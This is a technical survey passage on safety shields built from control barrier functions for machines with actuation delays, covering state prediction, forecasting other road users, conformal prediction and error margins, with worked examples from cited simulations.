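With an actuation delay $\tau$, the plant obeys $\dot x(t) = f(x(t),\,u(t-\tau))$. A command issued now will meet the state $x(t+\tau)$, so the barrier condition has to hold there. Control engineers call this the predicted state, $x_p(t)$, and the shield obtains it by adding up the plant's motion over the delay window:

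$$x_p(t) = x(t) + \int_0^{\tau} f\big(x(t+s),\,u(t+s-\tau)\big)\,ds.$$

The commands in this integral all date from before time $t$, so the shield already has them in its queue. The computer calculates the intermediate states by starting from the latest known state and moving forward in small steps, applying each committed command in turn.

For a linear plant, $\dot x(t) = Ax(t) + Bu(t-\tau)$, there is a closed formula:

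$$x_p(t) = e^{A\tau}x(t) + \int_0^{\tau} e^{A(\tau-s)}B\,u(t+s-\tau)\,ds.$$

The first term gives the state the plant would reach with no input. The second adds the effect of each committed command, carried forward from the moment it acts to the end of the window. For a car at position $p$, the formula reduces to

$$p_p = p + v\tau + \int_0^{\tau}(\tau-s)\,u(t+s-\tau)\,ds, \qquad v_p = v + \int_0^{\tau}u(t+s-\tau)\,ds.$$

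Because of the factor $\tau - s$, a command shifts the car's final position more if it acts early in the window than if it acts late.

The predicted state is useful because its own motion involves no delay. By definition $x_p(t)=x(t+\tau)$, so its rate of change is the plant's rate of change at time $t+\tau$. At that moment the plant is in state $x_p(t)$ and is carrying out the command issued at time $t$. Therefore

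$$\dot x_p(t) = f\big(x_p(t),\,u(t)\big),$$

which is the equation of the same plant without a delay. The shield can solve its old optimization with $x_p$ in place of $x$, and Molnar and colleagues note that an explicit delay-free formula such as the one above carries over in the same way. The idea is much older than shields for neural networks. Zhan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Belief-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning for Delay-Robust Policy Optimization*, mention the Smith predictor of 1957, which corrects for delays with a delay-free model of the plant and is still common in industry.

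In practice, a shield runs on a computer that issues a command at fixed intervals and holds it until the next one. Singletary, Chen and Ames (2020) analyzed this case in *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays*. If the delay lasts $n$ intervals, the shield keeps its last $n$ commands in a queue, runs the model through them, solves the optimization at the predicted state, and adds the new command to the end of the queue. Those $n$ commands are enough for the prediction, whereas the continuous formula needs the command at every instant. Because the plant keeps moving while a command is held, the shield also has to check the condition for every state the plant could reach before the next update.

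### A queue that is half coasting, half braking

Suppose the car from the earlier example is travelling at 20 m/s with an actuation delay of 1 s, and its queue holds 0.5 s of coasting at constant speed followed by 0.5 s of braking at 5 m/s². The car covers 10 m while coasting. During the queued braking it covers another $20\cdot 0.5 - \tfrac12\cdot 5\cdot 0.5^2 \approx 9.4$ m and slows to 17.5 m/s. It has then travelled 19.4 m and needs another $17.5^2/10 \approx 30.6$ m to stop. So 50 m is just enough, provided the next command is full braking.

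A shield that ignored the queue would have to guess what the car does during the window:

| Assumption about the next second | Distance at which the shield commands full braking | Result with the actual queue |
|---|---|---|
| The command acts at once | 40 m | Hits the obstacle at 10 m/s |
| The car holds its speed | 60 m | Stops 10 m short of the obstacle |
| The car follows the queue | 50 m | Stops just short of the obstacle |

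The last two rows assume that the queue has the same contents at the moment of decision. The order of the commands matters too. If the braking came before the coasting in the same queue, the car would cover only 18.1 m in the window, and 48.75 m would be enough.

The barrier condition makes the same correction before the situation becomes urgent. Suppose the car has the original queue and is 60 m from the obstacle, and the controller proposes to hold its speed. With $\gamma = 1$ per second, a filter that uses the current state finds 20 m to spare and passes the proposal. In the predicted state, the car is travelling at 17.5 m/s with 40.6 m of road left, only 10 m more than it needs to stop. The upper bound on acceleration is then $5\,(10/17.5-1) \approx -2.1$ m/s², so the shield replaces the proposal with gentle braking.

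### What the safety theorem requires

Molnar and colleagues prove that this method is safe under stated conditions. Suppose that some available input always satisfies the barrier condition, and that the commands in the queue at time 0 keep the plant in the region $h \ge 0$ until time $\tau$. Then a controller keeps the plant in that region for all later times if it varies smoothly enough with the predicted state and every command satisfies

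$$\dot h(x_p,u) \ge -\alpha(h(x_p)).$$

The proof assumes that the plant is safe until time $\tau$. The predicted state $x_p(t)$ obeys delay-free dynamics, so by the delay-free theorem, $h(x_p(t))$ is non-negative from time 0. Because $x_p(t)$ is the plant's real state at time $t+\tau$, the plant is also safe from time $\tau$ onward.

The theorem assumes that the system stays safe during the first window, and every delayed shield needs this safe start. It also assumes an exact prediction, which requires an exact model, an accurate reading of the plant's state and a known delay. Singletary and colleagues point out that the shield is in effect acting without feedback during the delay. If the car hits a patch of ice in that time, the commands already in the queue do not change. The usual remedy is to add a safety margin for model error. Singletary and colleagues prove that the system stays safe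 if the barrier condition holds for every state within the prediction's error.

If the shield assumes the wrong delay, it also predicts the state for the wrong moment. When Kiss and colleagues gave their predictor half the true delay and no margin, the simulated car broke its distance rule. Designers can make a varying delay constant by holding every command until the worst-case delay has passed, though *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Unobservable Random Delays* (2025) describes this as too conservative.

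The theorem requires that at least one available input satisfy its condition. Engineers call this control authority, and it depends on the choice of $h$. The spare distance used above already includes the car's braking limit, so full braking satisfies the condition whenever $h \ge 0$, and the shield never requires more than the brakes can deliver. For a car following another vehicle, Molnar and colleagues use a simpler function that limits the speed to a fixed multiple of the gap, $v \le 2d$ in their example. That can work behind a moving vehicle. In front of a fixed obstacle, it would let the car travel at 20 m/s at a distance of 10 m and then require braking of about 40 m/s², eight times the example car's limit.

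Kiss and colleagues treat the actuators' limits as a second constraint. Their filter corrects the rate at which the command changes, so a barrier function can cover the command as well as the plant's state. The distance rule and the acceleration limit can conflict even when each can be met alone, typically during braking, when keeping the required distance takes harder braking than the limit allows. Kiss and colleagues prove that the optimization has a solution exactly when each constraint can be met alone and, wherever the two push in opposite directions, the ranges they allow still overlap. Adding the braking distance to the barrier function shrinks the region where the two can conflict.

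Singletary and colleagues use a fixed backup controller instead. They count a state as recoverable if the backup controller can bring the plant to a small region known to be safe without breaking the rule on the way. The backup controller only issues commands within the limits, so every recoverable state has a feasible path to that region.

In a simulation by Kiss and colleagues with an exact model and a delay of 1.2 s, prediction kept the car within both constraints, as the theorem guarantees. The car's speed and safety margin followed those of a car without delay, and its acceleration command had the same shape, shifted in time.

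Less stable machines need prediction at much shorter delays. Molnar and colleagues simulated a Segway, a two-wheeled self-balancing vehicle, that had to duck under a moving obstacle. A filter designed for no delay worked until they added a 0.1 s delay. The Segway then hit the obstacle, and the filter commanded much larger motor voltages. With prediction and a margin for the obstacle's uncertain speed, the Segway got past by backing away and then pitching forward. Without delay, it had pitched backwards.

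Singletary and colleagues simulated a Segway that had to stay within half a metre of its starting point. An ordinary filter kept it within this limit at 40 updates per second, but failed at 20 updates per second or with a delay of 30 ms. A version that allowed for commands being held constant between updates and for errors in the state estimate kept it within the limit.

### Training a controller for the delay

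A learned controller must also cope with the delay, even if a shield checks its actions. *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (Alves Neto, 2026) surveys methods for doing so. The most direct one gives the controller both the last observed state and the queue. The number of possible inputs then grows exponentially with the delay, as in a safety game, so training needs far more data.

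Lee, Kim and Han (2026) prove in *Delayed Homomorphic Reinforcement Learning for Environments with Delayed Feedback* that this growth is avoidable when the system is deterministic, meaning that a state and an action determine the next state. Many combinations of old state and queue then lead to the same present state, so the controller can treat them as one, leaving at most as many distinct cases as there are states. Without gusts of wind, the 615 million combinations in the robot grid at a delay of ten steps would reduce to 63, one for each square. Merging combinations in this way is the reinforcement learning counterpart of predictor feedback.

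Lee and colleagues' practical method relies on late observations eventually arriving. Once they do, the training program can pair each action with the state in which it took effect, and use these pairs to train a controller as if there were no delay. It then trains the real controller, which sees only the old state and the queue, to match the first controller's actions. Lee and colleagues compared this with other methods on simulated robots. The scores below are for a two-legged runner and are averaged over all of training, so they also reflect how fast each method learned. Without delay, a standard algorithm scored 8,608.

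| Method | 5 steps of delay | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the delay | −276 | −281 | −262 |
| Add past actions to the state | 2,131 | 946 | 111 |
| Forecast the present state step by step | 1,753 | 555 | 553 |
| Lee and colleagues | 5,226 | 4,551 | 4,089 |

Ignoring the delay did not work even at five steps, and at twenty steps the best method in the table lost more than half the delay-free score. The method is exact only for deterministic systems, but it tolerated some randomness. Lee and colleagues added random errors to the commands of five simulated robots with a delay of ten steps. Each robot kept at least 90% of its undisturbed score when the errors were 5% of the largest command, and between 65% and 84% when they were 10%.

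The methods in the third row of the table forecast the present state and pass the forecast to the controller. Usually a learned model predicts one step ahead, takes its own output as the next input, and repeats this until it reaches the present. *Directly Forecasting Belief for Reinforcement Learning with Delays* (2025) explains that errors build up over these steps and can grow exponentially with the delay. It instead uses a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict all the missing states at once from the last observation, the queue and past rewards. On recorded robot data, these forecasts were considerably more accurate than the step-by-step ones. Alves Neto also covers recurrent networks, which learn their own summary of the past, and training under many different delays.

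### Why such a controller still has no guarantee

Even a perfect forecast would only turn the delayed problem into the delay-free one, in which a trained controller can still choose unsafe actions.

The theorems in this field also concern performance rather than safety. Lee and colleagues bound the expected reward lost by treating similar situations as identical, and the analysis of the transformer forecaster is also about performance. Good average performance doesn't rule out rare crashes, because a policy that crashes once in 10,000 runs may have nearly the same average score as one that never crashes.

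In his comparison of methods, Alves Neto lists the safety guarantees of four of the five families as "None" and rates those of the fifth, safe reinforcement learning, as strong. That family includes both barrier-function filters, which check every action, and methods that only keep the expected total of some safety cost below a limit and so allow some violations. For safety-critical systems, he recommends combining a controller that accounts for the delay with a safety filter.

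Training with a shield does not make the shield unnecessary. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) tested controllers that observe only part of the situation, a problem closely related to delay. Only the shielded controllers always obeyed the safety rule. When the researchers removed the shield after training, violations returned. Removing it gradually made violations much rarer than in controllers that had never had a shield, but did not eliminate them.

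### Should the controller and the shield share a predictor?

The controller and the shield both need to know the state at the end of the delay window, so computing it once for both saves processing time that would otherwise add to the delay. Sharing the prediction should also reduce interventions, because the controller's proposals fit the shield's check better. In the designs of Molnar and Kiss, the ordinary controller can use the same predicted state as the safety filter.

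A shield that uses the same forecast as the controller can miss the controller's mistakes. Suppose a learned forecast places the car 10 m further from the obstacle than it will be. The controller proposes to hold its speed because the road looks clear, and the shield allows this because it relies on the same forecast. A shield with its own predictor might have caught the mistake.

A shield that shares a learned forecaster with the controller also loses its independence from the learning algorithm, a property that *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) stresses. Each retraining then also changes the shield, and engineers have to re-establish any bound on the forecaster's prediction error.

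Zhan and colleagues found that forecasters trained separately and then frozen work poorly with a learned controller. The controller leads the machine into states missing from the forecaster's training data, where forecasts are poor and errors accumulate. The researchers therefore train the two together. But they aim for a higher score, which only requires forecasts good enough to support good decisions on average. A shield needs a limit on forecast error, including in states the controller seldom visits. A predictor based on the machine's physics does not depend on the controller's training data, although it too can be wrong where the physics is poorly known, such as on ice.

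The shield should probably compute its own prediction, from physical equations where possible, and make it available to the controller as an input. Sharing the prediction doesn't weaken the shield's safety guarantee, which holds whatever the controller proposes. The controller can also keep a learned forecaster for its own use, as long as the shield doesn't rely on it.

The controller and the shield must share the same command queue, and it must contain the commands that the shield actually sent. Singletary and colleagues' algorithm therefore stores the output of the optimization, not the controller's proposal. Suppose the controller proposes holding 20 m/s for a second, but the shield replaces every command with full braking. A forecast based on the proposals would have the car travel 20 m and still be moving at 20 m/s, when it will really travel 17.5 m and slow to 15 m/s. If the controller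 used its own proposals, its forecasts would be wrong after every intervention, when the car is closest to danger.

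## How does a shield predict what others will do during the delay?

A shield can predict its own machine's motion because it has the queue of commands the machine will carry out, but it has no such queue for anyone else. The path of the car ahead over the next second depends on how its driver uses the pedals, which the shield can detect only afterwards. The shield's estimate of that car's current state is also usually worse than its estimate of its own machine's, because readings of other cars arrive later and are less precise.

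The uncertainty also grows quickly with the delay. If another car can brake or accelerate at up to 5 m/s², a forecast that assumes constant speed can be wrong by 2.5 m after 1 s and by 10 m after 2 s.

### A barrier function that includes the environment

Molnar and colleagues extend the control barrier function to cover this case. Let $x$ be the state of the plant and $e$ the state of the environment, such as the position of the car ahead. Their "environmental" barrier function $H(x,e)$ is non-negative when the two together are safe. Without a delay, the shield must choose a command $u$ for which

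$$\dot H = \nabla_x H\,\dot x + \nabla_e H\,\dot e \;\ge\; -\alpha(H).$$

The first term is the effect of the plant's motion, which the command can change, and the second is the effect of the environment's motion, which the shield cannot change.

With an actuation delay $\tau$, the condition has to hold at the end of the delay window:

$$\dot H(x_p, e_p, \dot e_p, u) \ge -\alpha\big(H(x_p, e_p)\big).$$

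Here $x_p$ is the plant's predicted state, $e_p(t) = e(t+\tau)$ is the environment's state at the same future moment, and $\dot e_p$ is its rate of change then. Molnar and colleagues prove that if the system starts safe, a suitably smooth controller that always meets this condition keeps it safe. The proof is the same as for the plant alone, except that it treats the plant and environment as one system with two inputs, only one of which the shield controls.

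The theorem assumes that $e_p$ and $\dot e_p$ are correct, but the shield has to guess both.

### Two failures behind another car

Their rule for following another car, a speed $v$ of at most $2d$ at a gap $d$, gives $H = 2d - v$. With $\alpha(H) = 3H$ and a small term for air and rolling resistance left out, the delay-free filter permits any acceleration up to

$$u \le 2(v_1 - v) + 3(2d - v),$$

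where $v_1$ is the speed of the car ahead.

This is the filter that failed with a delay of 1 s, even behind a car at constant speed. To see why, suppose the automated car is travelling at 20 m/s, 12 m behind a car doing 15 m/s. The rule allows 24 m/s at that gap, so the filter permits an acceleration of up to 2 m/s². But if the queued commands hold the speed constant, the gap will have shrunk to 7 m by the time the new command acts. The limit will then be 14 m/s, and the car will be 6 m/s too fast.

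Molnar and colleagues then gave the filter a predictor, which ran the automated car's queued commands through the model and assumed that the car ahead would hold its speed. This worked until the car ahead braked at 2 m/s². After one second of such braking, that car is 1 m closer and 2 m/s slower than forecast. In the formula above, these errors together raise the permitted acceleration by $2\cdot 2 + 3\cdot 2\cdot 1 = 10$ m/s², which is twice the braking capacity of the car in the earlier examples. The automated car broke its rule again, until the filter included a margin for how hard the car ahead might brake.

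In their Segway simulation, the filter that got the Segway past the moving obstacle also relied on a wrong forecast, but the forecast's error had a known limit. The obstacle approached at 0.5 m/s, and the forecast assumed 0.45 m/s. The filter allowed for an error of up to 0.055 m/s, or 5.5 mm over the 0.1 s delay, which was slightly more than the actual error of 0.05 m/s. The filter also needed a forecast of the obstacle's acceleration, because a motor voltage changes the Segway's acceleration and only later its position. It assumed zero, which was correct. This test was much easier than traffic because the delay was short and the obstacle never braked or turned.

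### Three kinds of forecast

A constant-speed forecast is a single best guess. A shield can instead allow for every physically possible motion, or for a set of motions that is likely enough based on past data. Suppose the car ahead is travelling at 15 m/s, the delay is 1 s, and in recordings of similar traffic, 95% of drivers ended up no more than 1 m short of the constant-speed forecast.

| Forecast | Least distance the car ahead is assumed to cover | Guarantee |
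|---|---|---|
| Best guess: constant speed | 15 m | None if the driver brakes |
| Physical limit: braking at up to 8 m/s² | 11 m | Certain, if the limit is right |
| Calibrated on recordings | 14 m | About 95%, if this driver behaves like the recorded ones |

The method in the second row takes the same approach as the safety games. It gives the strongest guarantee, but the machine makes less progress. *Exposure-Window Online Occupancy Calibration and Learned Backups for Safe Navigation* (Hu, 2026) measured this loss on a simulated drone flying through a crowd. With its learned controller alone, the drone completed 95.5% of its tasks and had 39 collisions. A worst-case filter removed every collision, but the completion rate fell to 83.1%. In the extreme case, which roboticists call the "freezing robot problem", the places others might reach cover every path and the robot stops.

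A delay makes people's positions harder to predict. Hu's filter approves an action only if a backup manoeuvre could still bring the drone to a safe stop, which takes 1.2 to 1.3 s. If people can accelerate at up to 1 m/s², each person's possible position spreads by about 0.8 m in 1.25 s. With a further 0.5 s of actuation delay, the spread would be about 1.5 m.

Worst-case filters also need a justifiable limit on how others will behave. If the designers assume that cars never brake harder than 2.5 m/s², the guarantee no longer holds when a car ahead makes an emergency stop. If they assume 8 m/s², the controlled car always keeps a long following distance to allow for braking that rarely happens. The difficulty of choosing this limit is the main reason to use data.

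### Conformal prediction, step by step

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a record of past forecast errors into a region that contains the next outcome with a chosen probability. Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, applied it to robots and cars among pedestrians. For a shield with a delay, it would work like this:

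1. Train a forecaster, or choose a simple rule such as constant speed.
2. Take $k$ recordings that played no part in the training. In each, forecast the person's position at the end of the delay window and measure how far the forecast was from the true position.
3. Sort these errors from smallest to largest.
4. Choose a failure probability $\delta$ and calculate the rank $p = \lceil (k+1)(1-\delta) \rceil$, rounding up. The $p$-th smallest error is the radius $C$.
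5. At runtime, draw a circle of radius $C$ around each new forecast and treat the whole circle as occupied.

Suppose nine recordings of pedestrians give prediction errors of 0.1, 0.2, 0.25, 0.3, 0.4, 0.45, 0.5, 0.7 and 1.1 m, and the designers accept a failure probability of 20%. The rank is $\lceil 10 \cdot 0.8 \rceil = 8$, so the radius is the eighth-smallest error, 0.7 m.

This works because, if the next pedestrian is like the nine recorded ones, the new error is equally likely to take any of the ten places when all ten errors are ranked from smallest to largest. It exceeds the eighth-smallest recorded error only if it ranks ninth or tenth, which happens two times in ten. This holds however the errors are distributed and however good the forecaster is, although a poor forecaster gets a larger circle.

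The method also shows when there is too little data. For a failure probability of 5%, the rank would be 10, but there are only nine errors, so the radius is infinite. A finite radius at the 95% level requires at least 19 recordings.

A shield makes many forecasts, and any of them can be wrong. Lindemann and colleagues divide the permitted failure probability equally among the forecasts. With 20 time steps and an overall limit of 5%, each step is allowed 0.25%, which requires at least 399 recordings. They used 2,000 recordings from a pedestrian simulator, and in 498 of 500 new cases (99.6%) the pedestrians stayed inside their forecast circles throughout. This is well above the required 95% because dividing the probability allows for the worst case, in which failures never coincide. In practice, a person who strays from the forecast at one step tends to be off at the next one too.

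Dividing the allowed failure probability among individual decisions requires more recordings as the period gets longer. A car that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 in an hour. To keep the total failure probability for that hour at 1%, the designers would need about 3.6 million recordings.

Lindemann and colleagues also drove a car through a crossing with four pedestrians in the CARLA simulator. The car came too close in one run out of 100, where the theory permits five. The proof doesn't strictly cover this experiment, because they had enough data to calibrate for only 30 of the 60 steps, used the smallest of several calculated radii, and let the planner relax the safety constraint when it found no other plan.

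### Calibrated sets inside a shield

*Conformal Predictive Safety Filter for RL Controllers in Dynamic Environments* (Strawn, Ayanian and Lindemann, 2023) uses such circles in a filter around a controller trained by reinforcement learning, and collisions fell by 80%. The filter is a neural network that learned to avoid the circles through a penalty, so the stated probability applies only when the filter keeps the system outside them.

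*Distribution-Free Probabilistic Environmental Control Barrier Functions with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control* (Lee, Han and Chung, 2026) adds conformal prediction to the environmental barrier function and keeps the constraint strict. In its simulation, one car follows another under a rule of the same form as the one above, but without a delay. The filter uses 10,000 sampled accelerations of the car ahead to calculate how much braking to allow for. The result averaged 2.10 m/s², while the car ahead could brake at up to 8 m/s². In the same situation, the filter could therefore permit an acceleration 5.9 m/s² higher than a worst-case filter would.

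The ordinary conformal guarantee gives a probability averaged over all the sets of recordings the designers might have collected, but a shield runs with the one set they did collect, which may contain unusually gentle drivers. Lee and colleagues compensate by choosing a higher rank, at about the 99.2nd percentile of the errors instead of the 97.8th, so that the guarantee holds for at least 85% of possible sets. In 10,000 trials, each with new calibration data, the car met its safety target 52% of the time with the ordinary bound, which averaged 1.56 m/s², and 99.97% of the time with the stricter bound.

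Starting from a safe state, the car only had to stay safe for the next 0.1 s with a probability of at least 80%. The simulation drew a new, independent acceleration for the car ahead every 0.01 s, whereas a real driver who starts to brake usually keeps braking. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee doesn't cover such dependence over time. This dependence matters a great deal under a delay because, over 1 s, independent accelerations mostly cancel out, while steady braking at 2 m/s² brings the car ahead 1 m closer. Designers of a delayed shield should therefore calibrate on the error at the end of the whole window, as in the pedestrian example, because that error already reflects how long people keep braking.

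Another option is to adjust the bound while the machine runs. Hu keeps an acceleration bound $q$ for moving obstacles and updates it as

$$q \leftarrow q + \eta\,(m - \alpha),$$

where $m$ is the share of newly checked forecasts that missed, $\alpha$ is the target miss rate and $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. The bound stays between 0 and 1 m/s². In one set of tests, with $\eta = 0.05$ and $\alpha = 0.0025$, an update in which every forecast had missed raised the bound by about 0.05, and it took about 400 updates without a miss to bring it back down. Hu reports no collisions with the complete filter, which also included a learned backup controller.

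This version needs no assumption that the future resembles the recordings. Hu proves that the long-run average miss rate stays close to the target whatever the obstacles do, unless they often exceed the cap of 1 m/s². Because the guarantee covers only the average, the misses could all fall in the few seconds when someone is close. The bound also rises only after a miss, and a sensing delay would postpone the correction further. Other safe-control methods use adaptive conformal prediction in a similar way. *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2024) builds shields at runtime from adaptive regions around moving agents, and *Safety-Critical Control under Uncertainty via Adaptive Conformal Quantile Prediction Intervals* (2026) combines adaptive intervals with barrier functions.

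### When people react to the machine

The ranking argument requires the new case to be exchangeable with the recorded ones, meaning that their order carries no information. A pedestrian recorded in front of a slow car is not exchangeable with one in front of a fast car. The shield can cause this difference by changing how the car drives. People respond to the new driving, and the recordings no longer describe them. Binny (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, calls this an "endogenous distribution shift". In early work, Lindemann et al. and Strawn et al. both assume that this shift doesn't happen, which they consider approximately true for a machine that behaves in socially acceptable ways.

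Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, tested what happens when it does. Their simulated pedestrian moved away from an approaching car, but the forecaster assumed a constant walking speed. The regions were supposed to contain the pedestrian's whole path in 90% of runs. With a radius calibrated once, on pedestrians who didn't react, they contained it in almost none. Recalibrating after each change of plan also failed at first, because each new radius described how people had reacted to the previous plan. (A missed forecast was not necessarily a collision here, since this pedestrian was getting out of the way.)

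Their remedy is to enlarge the radius before each change of plan:

$$r_{\text{new}} = q + \beta\,\|\pi_{\text{new}} - \pi_{\text{old}}\|.$$

Here $q$ is the radius calibrated under the old plan, $\|\pi_{\text{new}} - \pi_{\text{old}}\|$ is the largest change in any of the car's commands, and $\beta$ limits how far the pedestrian's path can shift per unit of change. With this rule, the regions met the 90% target throughout, and the radius settled at about 0.78 m, compared with 0.54 m for the single calibration. The method needs a value for $\beta$, the limit on how strongly people react, and a first radius that is already safe. It also plans one situation in advance and repeats it 1,000 times between updates, unlike a shield that encounters each situation only once.

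The problem doesn't always appear. In a second simulation, with five other quadcopters, no method led to a collision and even the simple ones kept adequate coverage. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues attribute this to the other quadcopters having trained together with the same aim of avoiding collisions, so that a change in one machine's plan altered their behaviour very little.

The delay simplifies the forecast in one respect, because nobody can react to a command before it takes effect unless the car signals it in advance. What people do during the delay therefore doesn't depend on the action that the shield is checking. They may still react to the committed actions as they see the car carry them out, so the forecaster should receive the queue of those actions as an input, and the designers should collect their calibration data with the shield switched on.

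People can also behave differently from the recordings for reasons unrelated to the machine. *When Environments Shift* (2026) lists changes in traffic density, visibility and social norms as examples, and uses a robust form of conformal prediction. Such methods enlarge the prediction region so that the guarantee covers all behaviour within a set distance of the recorded behaviour, but someone has to choose that distance.

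Even without any shift, the guarantee holds only on average across people, so it can fail for a particular kind of person. If 5% of pedestrians are children who run, a region that holds for 95% of pedestrians could miss every one of those children. Similarly, a bound shared by slow and fast obstacles can be too small for someone who is standing still and suddenly sets off, so Hu keeps separate bounds for the two groups.

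### Learning how often others do something dangerous

The methods so far predict positions, but a shield can also learn a model that gives the probability of each possible next state after each action, and check actions against that model. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) sample every action in every state many times, calculate a confidence interval for each probability, and assume the worst values inside the intervals. The shield tracks how much probability of breaking the rule is still allowed and permits only choices that stay within that limit in the worst case. The guarantee holds if all the true probabilities lie inside their intervals, and the designers choose how confident they want to be of that.

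The intervals matter most for rare events. Suppose a pedestrian waited at the kerb in all 100 recorded time steps. The observed frequency of stepping out is zero, so a shield that used it as the probability would treat stepping out as impossible. The 95% interval that Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use runs from zero to 3.6% per step. After 10,000 such steps, the upper end falls to 0.04%.

In their tests on small simulated tasks, such as a version of Pacman, shields built from simple estimates often missed the required safety level when there were few samples. Shields built from intervals met it, but rewards were lower until more data arrived. In one task, the intervals were at first so wide that no shield could meet the requirement. Designers must also know either which transitions are possible or the smallest probability that any possible transition can have, because no number of samples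 can prove that a transition is impossible.

This approach handles reactions better than a fixed conformal region because the model has separate probabilities for each of the machine's actions. But it requires samples of every action in every state. A simulator can provide them, but it would be unsafe to collect them by driving at real pedestrians thousands of times.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues do not consider delays. A delayed shield would have to simulate all the queued actions with the learned model, and small uncertainties would add up. With only 100 recorded steps, the chance that the pedestrian steps out could be as high as 3.6% per step. With ten committed actions, the chance that this happens before the next command takes effect could then be as high as 31%. With 10,000 recorded steps, that total is at most about 0.4%.

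## How accurate must the predictions be?

A safety margin can make up for an imperfect forecast only if the designers know how wrong the forecast can be by the end of the delay. How fast errors grow during the delay depends on the machine and on what the forecast leaves out.

### How errors grow during the delay

Suppose a forecast assumes that the car ahead will hold its speed, but that car may brake or accelerate at up to $a$. After $t$ seconds, its speed can differ from the forecast by at most $at$. Adding up this speed error over a delay $\tau$ gives the position error:

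$$\varepsilon_v = a\tau, \qquad \varepsilon_s = \int_0^{\tau} at\,dt = \frac{a\tau^2}{2}.$$

Doubling the delay therefore doubles the speed error and quadruples the position error.

If the car's measured position can be off by up to $s_0$ and its measured speed by up to $v_0$, the bounds increase to $v_0 + a\tau$ for speed and $s_0 + v_0\tau + a\tau^2/2$ for position. An error in measured speed adds more to the position error the longer the delay lasts.

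Errors grow this slowly only because a car's position has no effect on its acceleration. In other machines an error can feed on itself. A balancing robot that leans slightly further than predicted also falls faster than predicted, which makes it lean further still. Let $L$ be the machine's sensitivity, meaning that two states a small distance apart move apart at no more than $L$ times that distance per second. If errors in the model add at most $w$ per second, an initial error $\varepsilon_0$ can grow to

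$$\varepsilon(\tau) \le \varepsilon_0 e^{L\tau} + \frac{w}{L}\left(e^{L\tau}-1\right).$$

For the Segway that Molnar and colleagues simulated, the published parameters imply that an error near the upright position can grow at a rate of about 4.1 per second. It can grow by a factor of 1.5 over the simulated delay of 0.1 s, and would grow by a factor of about 60 over 1 s.

*Neural Operators for Predictor Feedback Control of Nonlinear Delay Systems* (Bhan, Qin and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar bound that also covers errors in the queue, which arise when an actuator does not execute its commands exactly. The sum of the errors in the starting state and the queue can grow by a factor of at most $\max(1, L\tau)\,e^{L\tau}$. This factor is 2.7 when $L\tau = 1$, about 15 when $L\tau = 2$, and 218 when $L\tau = 4$.

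General bounds of this kind can be far too pessimistic. For a simple car model with $L = 1$ and a delay of 2 s, an initial speed error of 1 m/s leads to a position error of 2 m and a speed error of 1 m/s, while the bound allows a combined error of almost 15. A designer who can calculate the error from the machine's own equations can use a much smaller margin.

A learned predictor adds its own error. Bhan and colleagues trained neural networks to replace the step-by-step calculation of the predicted state, which made prediction orders of magnitude faster for a simulated robot arm with five links. They prove that a network can approximate the predictor as closely as desired, but they don't establish how large the network must be or how much data it needs. If the network's error is at most $\varepsilon$, the machine settles near its target instead of exactly on it, and a larger $\varepsilon$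 leaves it further away. This guarantee holds only if $\varepsilon$ is small enough and the machine starts within a certain range. It covers only stability, so a shield would still need a separate safety margin.

An incorrect delay estimate also causes prediction errors. *Minimizing Conservatism in Safety-Critical Control for Input-Delayed Systems via Adaptive Delay Estimation* (Kim, Daş and colleagues, 2024) bounds this error by the sum of two parts. The first comes from applying the wrong command at each moment of the prediction. It is zero if the commands are constant, but otherwise it can grow exponentially. The second comes from predicting the state for the wrong time. If a car is closing in on another at 6 m/s and its delay estimate is 0.6 s too short, the predicted gap is off by 3.6 m even if the car's commands never change.

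### From an error bound to a safety margin

Once the designers have an error bound, they can tighten the barrier condition by the largest amount that the error could change it. If the predicted state $\hat x_p$ is within $\varepsilon_x$ of the true one, the tightened condition that Molnar and colleagues give has the form

$$\dot h(\hat x_p,u) - \left(L_1 + L_2\|u\|\right)\varepsilon_x \;\ge\; -\alpha\big(h(\hat x_p)\big).$$

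The constants $L_1$ and $L_2$ measure how quickly the terms of the condition change with the state. The part with $\|u\|$ is there because a command's effect can also depend on the state, so a stronger command has a less certain effect.

For the car-following filter described earlier, the margin is easy to work out by hand. The worst case is that the car ahead is closer and slower than forecast. Let $v_p$ be the automated car's predicted speed, $d_p$ the predicted gap and $v_1$ the speed of the car ahead. With the gains of 2 and 3 that Molnar and colleagues used, and without resistance, the filter permits

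$$u \le 2(v_1 - \varepsilon_v - v_p) + 3\big(2(d_p - \varepsilon_s) - v_p\big).$$

The errors lower the limit on acceleration by $2\varepsilon_v + 6\varepsilon_s$, which equals $2a\tau + 3a\tau^2$. Molnar and colleagues assumed that the car ahead accelerates or brakes at no more than $a = 2.5$ m/s². With a delay of $\tau = 1$ s, the limit falls by $5 + 7.5 = 12.5$ m/s².

This is more than twice what the brakes in the earlier examples can deliver, but about 2.1 m of extra gap makes up for it, because each extra metre raises the limit by 6 m/s². If both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, a filter with a perfect forecast lets the automated car hold its speed at a predicted gap of 10 m, and the filter with the margin lets it do so at 12.1 m.

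| Delay | Speed error | Position error | Reduction in permitted acceleration | Extra gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 0.25 m/s | 0.01 m | 0.6 m/s² | 0.1 m |
| 0.5 s | 1.25 m/s | 0.31 m | 4.4 m/s² | 0.7 m |
| 1 s | 2.5 m/s | 1.25 m | 12.5 m/s² | 2.1 m |
| 2 s | 5 m/s | 5 m | 40 m/s² | 6.7 m |

This margin restored safety in the simulation described earlier. Because the car ahead braked less hard than the filter assumed, the margin kept the automated car slightly further back than necessary. Only braking by the car ahead is dangerous here, so the designers can use its braking limit and ignore how hard it might accelerate.

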